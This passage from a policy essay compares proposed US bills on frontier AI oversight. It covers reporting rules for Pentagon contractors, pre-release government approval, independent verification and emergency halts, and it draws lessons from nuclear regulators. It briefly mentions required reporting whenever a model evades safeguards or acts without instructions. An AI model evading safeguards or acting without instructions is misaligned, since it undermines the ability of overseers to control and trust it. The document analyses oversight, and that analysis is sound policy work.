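Congress is considering less ambitious changes. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. As Vincent describes the bill, the defense secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would have to disclose who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and any time a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days of deciding the problem is significant.

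This would give the military regular reports of problems with the products it uses, which it now lacks. Seven days is also short compared with the years it took RBMK operators to learn about the flaw in their control rods. But the companies would report on themselves, to a department whose leaders have told it to hurry. The bill's safety guidance would be voluntary, and its main provisions give no new reviewer the power to stop a deployment. Banks presented the bill chiefly as protection against insider threats and theft.

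Three other bills would regulate developers whether or not they work for the military. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. That version combined audits and incident reports with uniform national standards, to avoid differing state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

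| Proposal | Who would check the model | Who could stop it | Historical condition it meets | Condition it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI project board | Technical teams, then the board | Staff briefly, then the board; the president | Reviewers with binding power | Findings that outsiders can read |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | The contractor reports on itself | Nobody new | The customer learns about hazards | An independent reviewer who can refuse |
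| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organizations | The government | Outside review backed by power | Binding written requirements |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | The government, by withholding approval | A decision before release | A check before internal use |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | Written requirements and experts on site | Rules in force before the pressure comes |

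MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That could be an improvement, because a company can prepare for a known procedure and can challenge an unfair decision more easily than an informal request.

SAFE AI goes further by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues argue would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would help with the problem of monthly releases by giving testers time, but they would also be the hardest rule to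 defend if Chinese developers were catching up.

A weakness of all three bills is that they would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American companies grow and export. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power, and Congress took 20 years to separate the two roles. The excuse for keeping them together was a shortage of experts, which is a fair argument today. Naval Reactors shows that one office can do both jobs well, but its directors serve eight-year terms, while the president can fire a commerce secretary at any time. A regulator could more easily refuse approval if its head had a fixed term and had to publish the reasons for each approval.

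Timing is the other difficulty. Most of SAFE AI's measures would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for a company releasing a model every month to release 18. The commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the government could stop a model but would have no binding standard for deciding when to do so.
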